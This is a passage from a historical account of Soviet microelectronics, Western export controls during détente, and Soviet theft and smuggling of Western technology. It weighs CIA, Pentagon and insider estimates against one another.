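A is the area of the chip in square centimetres, D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and e is about 2.718. If a clean factory has 2 defects per square centimetre and a dirty one has 10, their yields on a chip of a quarter of a square centimetre are 61 percent and 8 percent. If the chip doubles in area, the yields fall to 37 percent and 0.7 percent. The clean factory's yield is then about 55 times the dirty one's, up from about 7 times, although both use the same design and neither has become dirtier.

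Soviet designers worked around this problem by building many of their processors as bit-slice devices, in which several simpler chips each handle a few bits of a number and together do the work of one processor. Western firms also built bit-slice processors, but not in metal-oxide technology, which was best suited to single-chip processors and inefficient for bit-slice designs. CIA analysts concluded that Soviet factories had trouble making the larger single chips.

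Pure materials could be as hard to obtain as machines. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires. The Japanese handed it over in Yerevan in December 1976, with enough documentation to build duplicates. The factory was rated at 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of its capacity for that period. The CIA report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment. The case is a rare direct test of how Soviet industry performed when it had everything except the materials, although plated wire is not a chip technology.

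Low output then made production harder to improve. American manufacturers told analysts that making chips in very large numbers quickly showed which steps caused the most rejects. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA, working from fragmentary information, suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower, which would be about 60,000 to 600,000. Wellman cites Yury Nesterikhin, who directed a computing institute in Novosibirsk, as saying that Soviet microprocessors cost buyers ten times as much as those made elsewhere.

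### Soviet equivalents and their dates

The processor dates below come from the CIA, which dated Soviet chips by the earliest reference it could find. The memory dates, which compare Intel with Angstrem, come from Malashevich and Malashevich. A kilobit is 1,024 bits.

| Western chip | Western date | Soviet equivalent | Soviet date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 3002 | 1974 | K589 | 1977 | 3 |
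| Intel 8080A | 1973 | K580 | 1978 | 5 |
| General Instrument CP-1600 | 1975 | K581 | 1979 | 4 |
| Texas Instruments SBP-0400 | 1975 | K582 | 1979 | 4 |
| AMD 2901 | 1975 | K1804 | 1981 | 6 |
| Motorola 10800 | 1975 | K1800 | 1982 | 7 |
| Intel 8086 | 1977 | K1810 | 1983 | 6 |
| Intel 4-kilobit memory | 1974 | Angstrem 4-kilobit | 1975 | 1 |
| Intel 16-kilobit memory | 1977 | Angstrem 16-kilobit | early 1978 | about 1 |
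| Intel 64-kilobit memory | 1979 | Angstrem 64-kilobit | 1979 | 0 |

Intel's 8080 and 8086 reached the market in 1974 and 1978, a year later than the CIA's dates, so the CIA's estimates of the Soviet lag for each may be a year too long. The contrast between processors and memory is more puzzling. Malashevich and Malashevich claim that Zelenograd's chips trailed the world's best by zero to three years from 1964 to 1980 and were occasionally ahead. The CIA put the lag in memory at three to five years and thought the Soviet 64-kilobit chip had probably reached only sample production by the early 1980s.

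Much of this disagreement comes from what each side counted. The insiders dated a chip from when it was first issued by Angstrem, the pilot plant of a research institute. A pilot plant can hand-pick a few working chips from a poor batch, while a computer factory needs thousands at an affordable price. Malashevich and Malashevich admit that Soviet output was far below foreign levels because the state could not afford enough production plants. In what they call the start of a "fatal decline", the pilot plants had to fill orders themselves, which left them little capacity for trying out new materials and processes. The CIA counted first deliveries and said that allowing for volume and quality would lengthen the American lead by at least several years.

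### What a lag in years means

Chips improved so fast that even a constant lag in years meant a growing gap in capability. Suppose that capability, such as the number of transistors on a chip, doubles every two years. The leader's chips are then 2^(L/2) times as capable as those of a country L years behind, or 8 times as capable if the lag is six years. If the leader's chip has 8,000 transistors, the follower's has 1,000, a difference of 7,000. Ten years later the leader's has 256,000 and the follower's 32,000. The follower is still six years and a factor of 8 behind, but the difference has grown to 224,000.

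A follower can fall further behind in absolute terms even as its lag shrinks. If the leader's chips double in performance every two years, cutting the lag from 11 years to 5 over a decade would reduce the leader's advantage from a factor of about 45 to less than 6. The follower's chips would improve 256-fold and the leader's 32-fold, but the absolute difference between them would grow about 27-fold. The lag in years matters most for a device that needs a fixed amount of computing, since the follower only gets it later, while the ratio matters more in a contest between two machines.

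### Did the lag really shrink?

Lind and Mastanduno cite a 1978 estimate that the United States led the Soviet Union in electronics by two to five years. The estimate came from Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort and so had an interest in showing that it worked. His figure was for the whole American lead, not just the part due to the controls.

Seven years later the Office of the Secretary of Defense published a paper with a more dramatic claim, that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six in 1985. The Office attributed the change largely to Western equipment, of which Soviet buyers and agents had obtained more than 2,500 major pieces for chip factories. The paper's declared purpose was to help protect Western technology, so a rapid Soviet advance suited its argument.

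The CIA's report of March 1985 supports only the later figure. It also put the Soviet Union four to six years behind in microprocessors, but its dates don't show the lag falling from 10 or 12 years. The Soviet processors of 1977–79 trailed the chips they were modeled on by three to five years, and most of those of 1981–83 trailed by six or seven, though one unidentified copy of Intel's 8088 trailed by four. The first microprocessor, Intel's 4004, appeared only in 1971, so nobody could have been 10 years behind in microprocessors in 1975.

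The larger estimate must therefore refer to older kinds of circuit or to manufacturing as a whole, where it is more believable because Soviet industry put integrated circuits into a medium-sized computer seven or eight years after RCA. Soviet chip-making probably did improve a great deal in the 1970s. A 1983 intelligence estimate called Western technology a major factor in Soviet microelectronics advances since the early 1970s. But the estimates of 10–12 years and four to six years seem to measure different things, and the CIA expected the lead in microprocessors to grow again as 32-bit chips matured.

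East Germany's one-megabit memory chip later showed that the date of a first sample could understate the lag in production. The state firm Carl Zeiss Jena presented its first samples to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, in September 1988, only a few years after Japanese firms had begun mass-producing such chips. In October 1989 the chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, told the Politburo that East German microelectronics cost several times the international level and needed subsidies of more than 3 billion marks a year. The state collapsed before the chip reached large-scale production.

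### Refusal to sell or failure to absorb

The best argument that the embargo held back Soviet chip-making is that COCOM cut factories off from most foreign equipment and materials. An American or Japanese chip-maker could buy furnaces, instruments and purified materials from specialist firms in several countries, but Malashevich and Malashevich say the Soviet industry had to make everything for itself. By 1966 two Zelenograd plants were producing 15 special materials and 20 types of equipment. Intelligence officers brought in foreign samples, but too few to supply an industry. This evidence supports Philip Hanson's judgement that the embargo probably delayed Soviet progress.

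The 2,500 pieces of equipment are hard to reconcile with that account, as are the hundreds of tons of chip-grade silicon that the Soviet Union bought without export controls before 1980. If those purchases narrowed the lag as much as the Pentagon claimed, a complete embargo would have held Soviet chips back considerably further. Yet even with this equipment and silicon, Soviet factories made, by the CIA's best estimate, no more than a hundredth as many microprocessors as the rest of the world.

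Lind and Mastanduno blame the lag more on poor absorption than on lack of access, and poor absorption also explains this shortfall better. The CIA report describes why absorption was poor. Planners could not respond quickly to design changes, so new products ran short of parts. Managers met their quotas at the expense of quality and gained little by taking risks. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done, and design institutes worked so separately from factories that some products had to be redesigned before a plant could make them.

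The Western machines that the Soviet Union obtained did not necessarily go where they were most useful. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a truck plant, a military factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Soviet organizations often outbid one another for Western equipment and created shortages at home. A market economy under embargo would also have had to ration scarce imports, but it would have had prices as some guide to who could use them best.

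Miller puts more weight on the decision to copy. He argues that in such a fast-moving field, copying American chips "condemned them to backwardness" (quoted in Lind and Mastanduno). Like the designers of the ES EVM, chip-makers who copied had to wait for each new original, and by the time their copy worked, the original's maker had moved on to a newer design. This explains why the lag persisted, but not its length. Japanese firms also began with American technology, and by the mid-1980s they were making the most advanced memory chips. They had both open access to Western equipment and competition at home, so their success does not show which lack held the Soviet Union back more.

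Malashevich and Malashevich date the steady decline of Soviet microelectronics to about 1980, when the United States tightened its controls after the invasion of Afghanistan. The timing is consistent with the embargo having worked, but the two insiders, who had every reason to blame COCOM, attribute the decline to a shortage of production plants, the overloading of the pilot plants, and other reasons they do not name. The CIA thought that a complete Western factory or detailed know-how could close a particular gap, but perhaps only temporarily. Each new generation of chips needed new machines, which Soviet industry had to obtain abroad again or spend years developing itself. The embargo probably added a few years to some of those delays, but it explains the low output, high prices and poor quality much less convincingly, because these persisted even where the equipment had arrived.

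## Western machine tools and computers sold during détente

For nearly twenty years after the war, the United States kept an almost complete trade embargo on Eastern Europe. It began to dismantle the embargo around 1970, and Soviet organizations could then buy precision machine tools, large computers and truck-making equipment that Washington would earlier have refused them. If Western refusals had caused the Soviet Union to lag, copy and arm, it should have done less of all three as refusals became rarer. Thane Gustafson examined Soviet use of Western imports in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND Corporation study published in 1981, after relations had soured again.

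### Why the West sold more

*Should We Sell to the Russians?*, a 1964 staff report in the trade magazine *Electronics*, found that America's allies were already selling electronic equipment to communist countries while American firms could not. Britain particularly wanted to export computers. According to historian Frank Cain in the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, Washington compromised to keep Britain in COCOM, letting it sell its slower computers but keeping strict control of the faster ones.

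President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger also hoped that trade would give Soviet leaders something to lose by behaving aggressively. In May 1972 the two governments signed their first agreements limiting nuclear arms. By June 1974 they had also signed eleven agreements that increased technical visits between the countries tenfold. Gustafson adds that Americans were confident at the time in their military strength and the superiority of their civilian technology.

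*U.S. Technology Exchange with the Soviet Union* (Wolf 1974) summarized a RAND project on whether to loosen controls, at what price and in exchange for what concessions. Congress mostly wanted more exports, but it was already growing uneasy. In October 1974 it passed a bill that required the Secretary of Defense to review proposed exports to communist countries, according to *Enrolled Bill S. 3792* (1974), which the Office of Management and Budget wrote for President Ford.

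### The growth in exceptions

COCOM loosened its controls by shortening its lists and granting more exceptions. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives the value of the exceptions in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | All approved exceptions | Approved computer requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 11 | – |
| 1969 | 19 | – |
| 1971 | 56 | 21 |
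| 1972 | 124 | 66 |
| 1973 | 106 | 80 |
| 1974 | 119 | 120 |
| 1975 | 185 | 147 |
| 1976 | 162 | 123 |
| 1977 | 214 | 168 |

The total grew about nineteenfold in ten years, or roughly elevenfold after inflation. Computer sales grew eightfold between 1971 and 1977. Computers must account for most of the growth after 1971, but their exact share cannot be calculated from these figures. The two columns must have been compiled somewhat differently, because computer sales exceed the total in 1974.

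COCOM formally refused only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. The committee was stricter than these figures suggest, because applicants also withdrew many requests. In 1976 they withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that COCOM approved, and only $1 million of the withdrawn business was American. Some of those exporters may have given up for commercial reasons, but others had probably learned that COCOM would refuse them.

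Exceptions covered only a small part of East–West trade, because most of what Soviet planners bought was not embargoed. Soviet imports of chemical equipment from the developed West rose from 84 million rubles in 1970 to 1,319 million in 1978, and American firms supplied about 3 percent of the 1978 total.

### The Bryant grinders

In August 1972 the US Department of Commerce approved the sale to the Soviet Union of 168 precision grinders made by the Bryant company of Vermont. The machines ground raceways, the grooves in which the balls roll, for miniature ball bearings. Commercial aircraft use such bearings, and so do the gyroscopes that track a missile's direction. A gyroscope contains a fast-spinning wheel that holds its orientation, and an uneven bearing makes the wheel drift. Over a 10,000-kilometre flight, a heading error of 0.005 degrees puts a warhead about 550 metres to one side of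 its target.

Bryant had tried to sell such machines to Moscow before, but the government blocked the sale. A Senate internal security subcommittee investigated it in *Proposed shipment of ball bearing machines to U.S.S.R* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 1961). The 1972 approval became notorious because less than a year later the Soviet Union began to flight-test missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can be aimed at separate targets. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, was among those who connected the two events. According to a version quoted on the blog WeaponsMan, the grinders enabled the Soviet Union to fit MIRVs and make its missiles more accurate.

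The dates make this unlikely. Designers had to choose their guidance instruments well before the first test flight, and Bryant still had to deliver the grinders after August 1972. American intelligence agencies concluded that the machines arrived too late to have been crucial to developing the new missiles. Edwin Speaker of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Soviet intercontinental missiles had flown with reasonably good gyroscopes before the sale. The Russian bearing maker OK-Loza traces such work to a decree on supplying precision bearings for rocket guidance, which Stalin signed in May 1949.

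An American refusal to sell Bryant's grinders would not have kept such machines out of Soviet factories, which had already bought similar ones from manufacturers outside the United States. Bryant's grinders were no longer the most precise on the market, and some American firms were using Japanese ones made by Seiko Seiki.

The grinders could still have helped the Soviet Union make more bearings. Speaker estimated that American manufacturers rejected about nine of every ten bearing sets they made for missile guidance. He also thought that the Soviet SS-19 missile program alone would need the full output of a fairly large national industry. At that rejection rate, a factory has to make 1,000 sets to get 100 usable ones. If better machines doubled the usable share, it would need to make only 500, though the missiles would get bearings of the same standard as before. Gustafson suspects that the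 imported grinders mainly benefited civilian customers, who had previously had to accept second-quality bearings.

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who interviewed many guidance engineers, gives a broader reason for doubt in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He treats accuracy as depending on a whole system, including instruments, computing, gravity data and years of test flights. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so improving a single part often reduces the total error only slightly. Suppose bearing errors alone would cause a typical miss of 200 metres, and all other errors 400 metres. Together they cause a miss of √(200² + 400²), or about 447 metres. Halving the bearing error lowers this to about 412 metres, an 8 percent improvement.

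Soviet engineers meanwhile learned to build the grinders themselves, if the Soviet press accounts that Gustafson collected are accurate. The main Soviet producer, the Il'ich factory in Leningrad, had tried and failed to make machines of this precision in the late 1950s. When Bryant's president toured the factory some ten years later, he reportedly told his hosts that he could give them all his drawings and they would gain nothing. Soviet leaders decided in 1971 to try again. Around 1974 a commission from Moscow tested two Bryants, two exact copies of them and two machines of Soviet design side by side, and all six worked. The factory built ten machines largely by hand in 1975 and 1976, and by 1979 two Leningrad plants were turning out 234 a year.

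Fear of an embargo played some part in the Soviet decision to build its own machines, since one of the Soviet articles explained that Bryant might stop selling at any time for political reasons. Gustafson gives more weight to the fast-growing demand for bearings and the burden of importing the machines, on which the Soviet Union said it had spent 215 million rubles in five years. The decision also came a year before Washington approved the sale, while relations were improving.

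### Computers sold on conditions

Britain's ICL wanted to sell two of its large 1906A computers to the Institute for High Energy Physics near Serpukhov, which then had the world's most powerful particle accelerator. Washington resisted but gave way in 1971, after Britain agreed to safeguards. British staff were to have access to the machines and check that the physicists were using them for physics. Washington proposed similar conditions for medium-sized computers in 1974.

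An inspector can see whether a computer is still in the room and whether its owner has added memory. Telling what a calculation is for is much harder, because particle physicists and weapon designers use some of the same mathematics. Inspectors also could not control what the institute's programmers learned from the machine and took elsewhere.

Control Data, whose machines led the field in scientific computing, sold a CDC 6200 to the international nuclear research institute at Dubna in the early 1970s. In 1977 it applied to sell the much faster Cyber 76, which the Soviet side wanted for weather forecasting. The Carter administration refused. The Cyber 76 was a version of the CDC 7600, which American nuclear weapons laboratories used, and opponents of the sale argued that a promise to use it only for forecasting would not keep it from military work.

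The fear of diversion was sometimes less reasonable. When Sperry Univac sold an 1100/10C computer to a design agency in the Soviet synthetic-rubber industry, critics worried that engineers from the nearby Tupolev aircraft plant would use it to calculate wing stresses. Gustafson points out that Tupolev had top priority and presumably had good computers already. An eight-year-old model would make more difference to the rubber industry, whose products also had military uses.

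### The Kama River truck plant

The Soviet Union built a truck factory on the Kama River in the 1970s and bought much of the machinery for it from the West. Antony Sutton, whose book the blog Exploring Real History (2019) reprints, cited the factory as a leading example of America arming its enemy. He put its area at 36 square miles and its output at 100,000 heavy vehicles a year. He argued that the Soviet Union had no automotive technology of its own, so the design, engineering and key equipment would all have to come from the United States.

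A 1979 CIA study, which Gustafson quotes at length, contradicts most of this. Trucks had long been the strongest part of the Soviet motor industry. The eight-ton Kama truck was entirely a Soviet design, and Soviet organizations planned the complex and built its workshops. They bought specialized machinery and the plans for its layout abroad. The American firm Pullman-Swindell designed three of the four foundries, and Soviet engineers designed the fourth.

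Sutton was right that the trucks had military value, and Soviet troops used them in Afghanistan in 1979. But any army can use heavy trucks, and the Soviet Union could have built others without Western help, though later. Its engineers probably gained more from the contract than from the machinery. A rotating Soviet team of 70 oversaw Pullman-Swindell's work in the United States and learned how an American firm organized design, costing and quality control. In 1976, a Pentagon panel under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, had this kind of learning in mind when it recommended that the government control know-how more tightly than finished products.

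### Leverage or rope

Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff, argued in *Foreign Policy* in 1978 for making trade with the Soviet Union conditional on its behaviour. He thought the United States should reward cooperation with access to American technology and punish aggression by withholding export licences, rather than impose an embargo or leave trade to the market.

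In July 1978, while Soviet courts were trying the dissidents Anatoly Shcharansky and Alexander Ginzburg, Carter refused Sperry Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French firm. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that they found the episode bewildering and that human rights should not decide export licences. French officials also criticized the refusal.

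Congress had already tried a broader version. The Jackson–Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. Moscow rejected the terms in January 1975, and Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union that year was less than half its 1973 level. Soviet buyers could also turn to other suppliers. American firms supplied 15 percent of Soviet metalworking machinery imports from the West in 1975 and less than 4 percent in 1978. These cases don't refute Huntington, because he wanted a steady policy and Washington's was erratic. But his approach required allies to refuse the same sales for the same reasons, and they had said plainly that they would not.

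Opponents of the trade liked to quote a line about capitalists selling the rope for their own hanging. Lind and Mastanduno call it Lenin's famous prediction, though nobody has found it in his writings. Their simplest argument was that a purchased item would end up in a weapon. Gustafson accepted that this could happen and favored controls on exports with clear military uses. But he doubted that any single sale could upset the military balance, because a major weapon depends on many technologies that take years to develop, and because Soviet arms makers relied less on imports than civilian industry did.

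A subtler argument is that a Western fertilizer plant frees Soviet money and engineers for missiles. This assumes that imports save resources, but some Western experts thought they used up more than they saved, since each ruble of imported equipment required about five more for supporting facilities and training. The argument also assumes that Soviet planners moved resources freely between civilian and military uses, which Gustafson found no evidence of.

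### What Soviet industry did with the imports

Gustafson found that imports helped most where Soviet engineers were already good. The experienced truck makers at Kama, for example, combined foreign methods with their own. The chemical industry began with almost no experience of modern plastics and fibres, and after twenty years of buying Western plants it still could not keep up by itself. By the end of the 1970s Western equipment produced between two thirds and all of the country's polyethylene, polypropylene, polyester and acrylic fibre. Soviet and East German engineers completed an advanced high-pressure polyethylene plant in Byelorussia in 1974 and won a State Prize for it, but Western firms then developed a more productive low-pressure process. Gustafson thought that easy access to imports may have held back Soviet chemical research.

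He blamed these failures to absorb Western technology on the same aversion to risk that hampered Soviet chip factories. Customers had few other suppliers, so a factory lost nothing by making an old product. The same obstacles held back Soviet inventions too. A deputy trade minister complained in 1979 that Japanese firms had built two steel plants under Soviet licence, using a continuous-casting method that the Soviet steel ministry had failed to introduce at home.

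Soviet leaders tried to reform research and development in the same years, but rarely in the industries that were importing most. Gustafson concluded that obstacles within the Soviet system had far more effect than the strictest embargo the West could devise. But his finding that military industries were among those best able to learn from Western technology is an argument for controls. He studied a few industries, using Soviet newspapers and interviews with Western businessmen. He warned that nobody knew enough to license exports according to how well the buyer could absorb the technology.

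### Did access change Soviet behavior?

Soviet engineers kept copying Western technology even when they were allowed to buy it, so lifting a restriction did not reliably end a Soviet program. The Il'ich factory reproduced the Bryant grinder even though it had the originals, and the ES EVM program went on following IBM throughout the decade. Buying did replace Soviet development in parts of the chemical industry, which remained dependent on imports. The clearest case of a refusal prompting a Soviet program came before détente. After the West embargoed industrial diamonds, the Soviet government made synthetic ones a high priority, and work continued even though prospectors had found large natural deposits in Yakutia by 1955. A Soviet institute produced the first Soviet ones in 1960.

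There is no sign that legal trade reduced espionage. The National Academies describe theft, illegal diversion and licensed sales as three channels that supplied the Warsaw Pact over the same years. Détente was only a partial test of this, because COCOM kept blocking the items with the most military value, which were also the ones most worth stealing. Opening trade in all goods might have reduced Soviet espionage, but no Western government considered doing so.

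Access to Western technology did not slow the Soviet arms buildup either. Gustafson's limited evidence on Soviet military spending showed a steady rise throughout the Brezhnev years, whether high-technology trade was growing or shrinking. This casts doubt both on the hope that trade would moderate Moscow and on the belief that it was paying for the missiles. He inferred that planners met the armed forces' needs first and divided the rest among everyone else. If so, Western sales mainly affected how much the civilian economy received.

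## Soviet theft and smuggling of Western technology

The Soviet Union kept up its theft of Western technology even as it bought more from the West. In 1970, as détente was beginning, the KGB set up Directorate T, a department for scientific and technical intelligence. Its officers abroad, known as Line X, found that friendlier relations made their work easier. In *Duping the Soviets*, a 1996 article for the CIA's journal, Gus Weiss recalls a Soviet agricultural delegation of 100 people, about a third of them known or suspected intelligence officers. On a tour of Boeing, another Soviet visitor put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Weiss handled technology policy under Nixon and Reagan and had warned for years about such collection, so he was not a neutral observer.

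### From a designer's request to a factory

A Soviet engineer who wanted to know how an American radar worked first asked his ministry. The ministry passed the request to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), which coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons. The VPK compiled requests from twelve ministries into a list of items to acquire. Each entry gave the item, the ministry that wanted it, its priority and the most a collector could spend. Many entries also named the company that had the item, and sometimes a person who worked there.

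In the mid-1970s, the radio industry ministry wanted documents on IBM's System/370, the model for the second generation of ES EVM computers. The VPK assigned the KGB to get them and named IBM as the source. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the VPK allotted about $140,000 for documents on the American space shuttle's control system and more than $3.5 million for a torpedo.

The KGB's Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad, typically posing as science attachés or trade officials. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, had no separate scientific service, but all of its roughly 1,500 officers abroad collected technology. The GRU probably met ten times as many requests as the KGB in communications equipment, and five times as many in missiles and spacecraft. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought GRU officers were bolder than the KGB's and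 knew better what the designers needed.

The intelligence services of Eastern Europe worked from the same list, often in return for Soviet economic concessions. One Polish officer posed as vice president of Polamco, a Polish-owned machinery firm in the United States. He befriended his neighbour William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft who was short of money. Over three years Bell sold him more than twenty secret reports for $110,000. The CIA describes the case in an April 1982 report included in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982).

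Collectors sent what they obtained to the Technical Center, a clearing house inside the State Committee for Science and Technology. *Moscow’s Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, calls the Center a "shadowy organization". The Center recorded and evaluated each item, then passed it to the ministries. Every institute and design bureau had to report monthly on what it had done with foreign technology. The Center used these reports to compile an annual account for the VPK.

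The VPK mostly wanted single samples and documents for its designers to study or copy. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran a separate program for factories that needed machines in quantity, buying them legally where possible and otherwise through smugglers. In one year in the early 1970s, the program illegally obtained 99 diffusion furnaces, which drive impurities into silicon, and 30 machines for growing silicon crystals. By 1985, American officials had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that had taken part in such deals.

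### What the program cost and saved

The CIA's 1982 report contained few numbers. The Pentagon published many more in an unsigned paper in September 1985. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at the paper's origin in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, telling his correspondent that the graphics and style might look familiar. The CIA had directed the study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985), so the two reports are not independent evidence. The table gives the main figures for the VPK's program.

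| Measure | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Money set aside | each year, late 1970s | about 500 million rubles |
| Requests on the list | each year, early 1980s | more than 3,500 |
| Requests fully met | 1976–80 | more than 3,500 |
| Documents collected | 1976–80 | more than 400,000, about 20 percent of them used |
| Pieces of equipment collected | 1976–80 | more than 30,000, about 50 percent of them used |
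| Research costs saved | 1976–80 | 1.4 billion rubles |
| Military research projects helped | each year, early 1980s | more than 5,000 |

Over five years the VPK set aside about 2.5 billion rubles and claimed savings of only 1.4 billion, but these figures don't prove that the program lost money. Much of the budget probably went unspent, because collectors met only about a third of the requests each year. The savings also exclude capital costs and any military benefit from getting better weapons sooner. The published dollar figures can't be compared directly, because the CIA converted the budget at $2.80 per ruble and the savings at $1.60.

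Weiss gives a much higher success rate, writing that Line X met between two thirds and three quarters of its requests. He may have been counting over a longer period. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requests each year and carried over the rest, they would have met 56 percent after two years and 70 percent after three.

The most valuable theft described in the 1985 paper was a set of documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter. Soviet officials estimated that the documents saved five years and the equivalent of $55 million in developing radars that let a fighter find and attack aircraft flying below it. Few thefts mattered this much. Western material changed the direction of only about a hundred projects a year and prompted several hundred new ones. In most of the other projects that used it, it raised the technical standard or shortened a stage of the work.

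The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* warned in 1987 that Soviet officials had reason to exaggerate their successes. American estimates could also be too high. In 1982 the CIA predicted that Bell's reports would save Poland and the Soviet Union hundreds of millions of dollars. By 1985 the estimate had fallen to several tens of millions of rubles, or very roughly $50 million to $150 million. The National Academies knew of no persuasive estimate of what the whole program was worth. They judged that the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind in most dual-use technology and was not catching up.

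### Vladimir Vetrov and the Farewell papers

Much of what the West knew about the VPK's list came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer trained as an engineer. While serving in Paris in the 1960s, Vetrov met Jacques Prévost, whom The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union* describes as a French trade representative working with French counterintelligence. Oleson's *Farewell Dossier* (2024) recounts that Prévost helped Vetrov hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris. By 1981 Vetrov was in Moscow, evaluating the material that Directorate T collected, and he volunteered to work for France. French intelligence gave him the code name Farewell.

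Vetrov photographed about 4,000 KGB documents, which described the program's goals, achievements and the items it still lacked. They also listed more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations and contained more than 100 leads on people Line X had recruited. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about Vetrov at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981 and offered him the documents. Reagan's officials thought they now understood how the troubled Soviet economy had kept up with American weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*.

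In 1983, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviet officials, many of them attached to the Ministry of Foreign Trade. Weiss says Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers and sources, and he claims that Soviet technology collection never recovered. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote more cautiously in 1985 that collection had become harder and more expensive than ever, but it expected Moscow to keep using brokers and its East European allies.

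By then Vetrov was no longer a source. Around early 1982 he stabbed a KGB colleague to death in a Moscow park and wounded a woman. Investigators discovered his espionage, and the Soviet authorities later executed him. In 1985 Mitterrand came to suspect, wrongly in Weiss's view, that Vetrov had been an American plant sent to test French loyalty. He dismissed the head of the French service.

### Faulty goods and the pipeline explosion

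The CIA could see from Vetrov's papers what Line X still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the agency's director, that the United States supply versions of some of these items that would look genuine but fail later. He thought the plan would work even if Moscow discovered it, because Soviet engineers would then distrust everything else Line X had collected.

Casey liked Weiss's idea. According to Weiss, the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI carried it out with help from American companies. Doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, while false plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss was well placed to know, but he was describing his own idea and gave few places or dates. He also wrote that Moscow never detected the operation, which would leave little Soviet evidence to check his account against.

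The columnist William Safire, who had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon administration, gave a more dramatic version in February 2004. He wrote in the Taipei Times (2004) that the CIA's computer sabotage had caused a huge explosion in Siberia. Thomas Reed, who had served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote in his memoir *At the Abyss* the same year that the explosion happened in 1982, when doctored software made a pipeline's pumps and valves raise the pressure until it blew up.

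Vasily Pchelintsev, a former KGB officer from the region, denied this. He remembered a pipeline explosion that year but blamed poor construction and said that nobody had died. Weiss's article also casts doubt on Safire's and Reed's accounts, because he mentioned turbines but not software or an explosion. Secrecy might explain the omission, although he wrote freely about the rest of the operation. The timing is tight as well. If Weiss proposed the plan in January 1982, the CIA had less than a year to alter the software, let Line X steal it and wait for Soviet engineers to install it. American agencies probably passed faulty equipment to the Soviet Union, but the explosion remains unproven.

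### A computer sent by way of South Africa

In late 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden intercepted a VAX-11/782, a powerful minicomputer from Digital Equipment. It was part of a shipment of seven VAX machines that Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, was trying to deliver to the Soviet Union. A VAX was valuable to Soviet industry not only for its calculating speed but also because engineers could use it to design chips.

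Mueller had supplied Soviet buyers since the early 1970s and at one time had more than 75 companies in Europe and the United States. For this deal he used front companies in South Africa and West Germany, which bought the computers in the United States as if for themselves, so the seller's paperwork did not show a Soviet customer. The Insider reports that the parts went to a private firm in South Africa before turning up in northern Europe. Customs officers seized 50 tons in Hamburg and, ten days later, another 100 tons in Helsingborg. The combined weight is far too much for one computer but could be that of seven machines with their related equipment.

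Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger put the captured computer on display in Washington that December. Some of the equipment still reached the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies. Between 1978 and 1983, Mueller had also delivered computers and chip-making machines worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

Soviet officials ran little risk in such deals. They usually agreed the terms in Moscow and paid by letter of credit into the dealer's bank account. The dealer then set up the front companies, arranged purchase, storage and shipping, and sometimes installed the equipment. Customs officers who opened a crate might find a false address but no Soviet buyer to arrest. The same method worked on a smaller scale in Austria, where about a hundred companies reportedly bought Western equipment and sent it east. Some manufacturers falsified the papers themselves, as Toshiba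 and Kongsberg later did.

### What theft was worth to East Germany

East German records give a better measure of the value of espionage than the VPK's claims. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) examines the information that East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989. It compares the flow of information on each industry with the gap between East and West German total factor productivity, which is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If espionage worked, the gap should have narrowed more in industries where informants supplied more information.

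Glitz and Meyersson estimate that, without industrial espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity was half the West German level, for example, it would have been about 43 percent of that level without espionage. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, cites an earlier version of the study, which estimated that the average gap would have been 9.5 percent bigger. The two figures measure slightly different things, but both suggest that East Germany benefited substantially.

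The result was similar when the researchers used output per worker, so it does not depend on how they calculated productivity. Causation is harder to establish because planners could have sent both spies and investment to the industries they cared about most. Most of the gain came from a few high-quality pieces of information. The benefit was greatest in industries already close to the West German level. Gustafson similarly found that legal imports helped most where Soviet engineers were already skilled.

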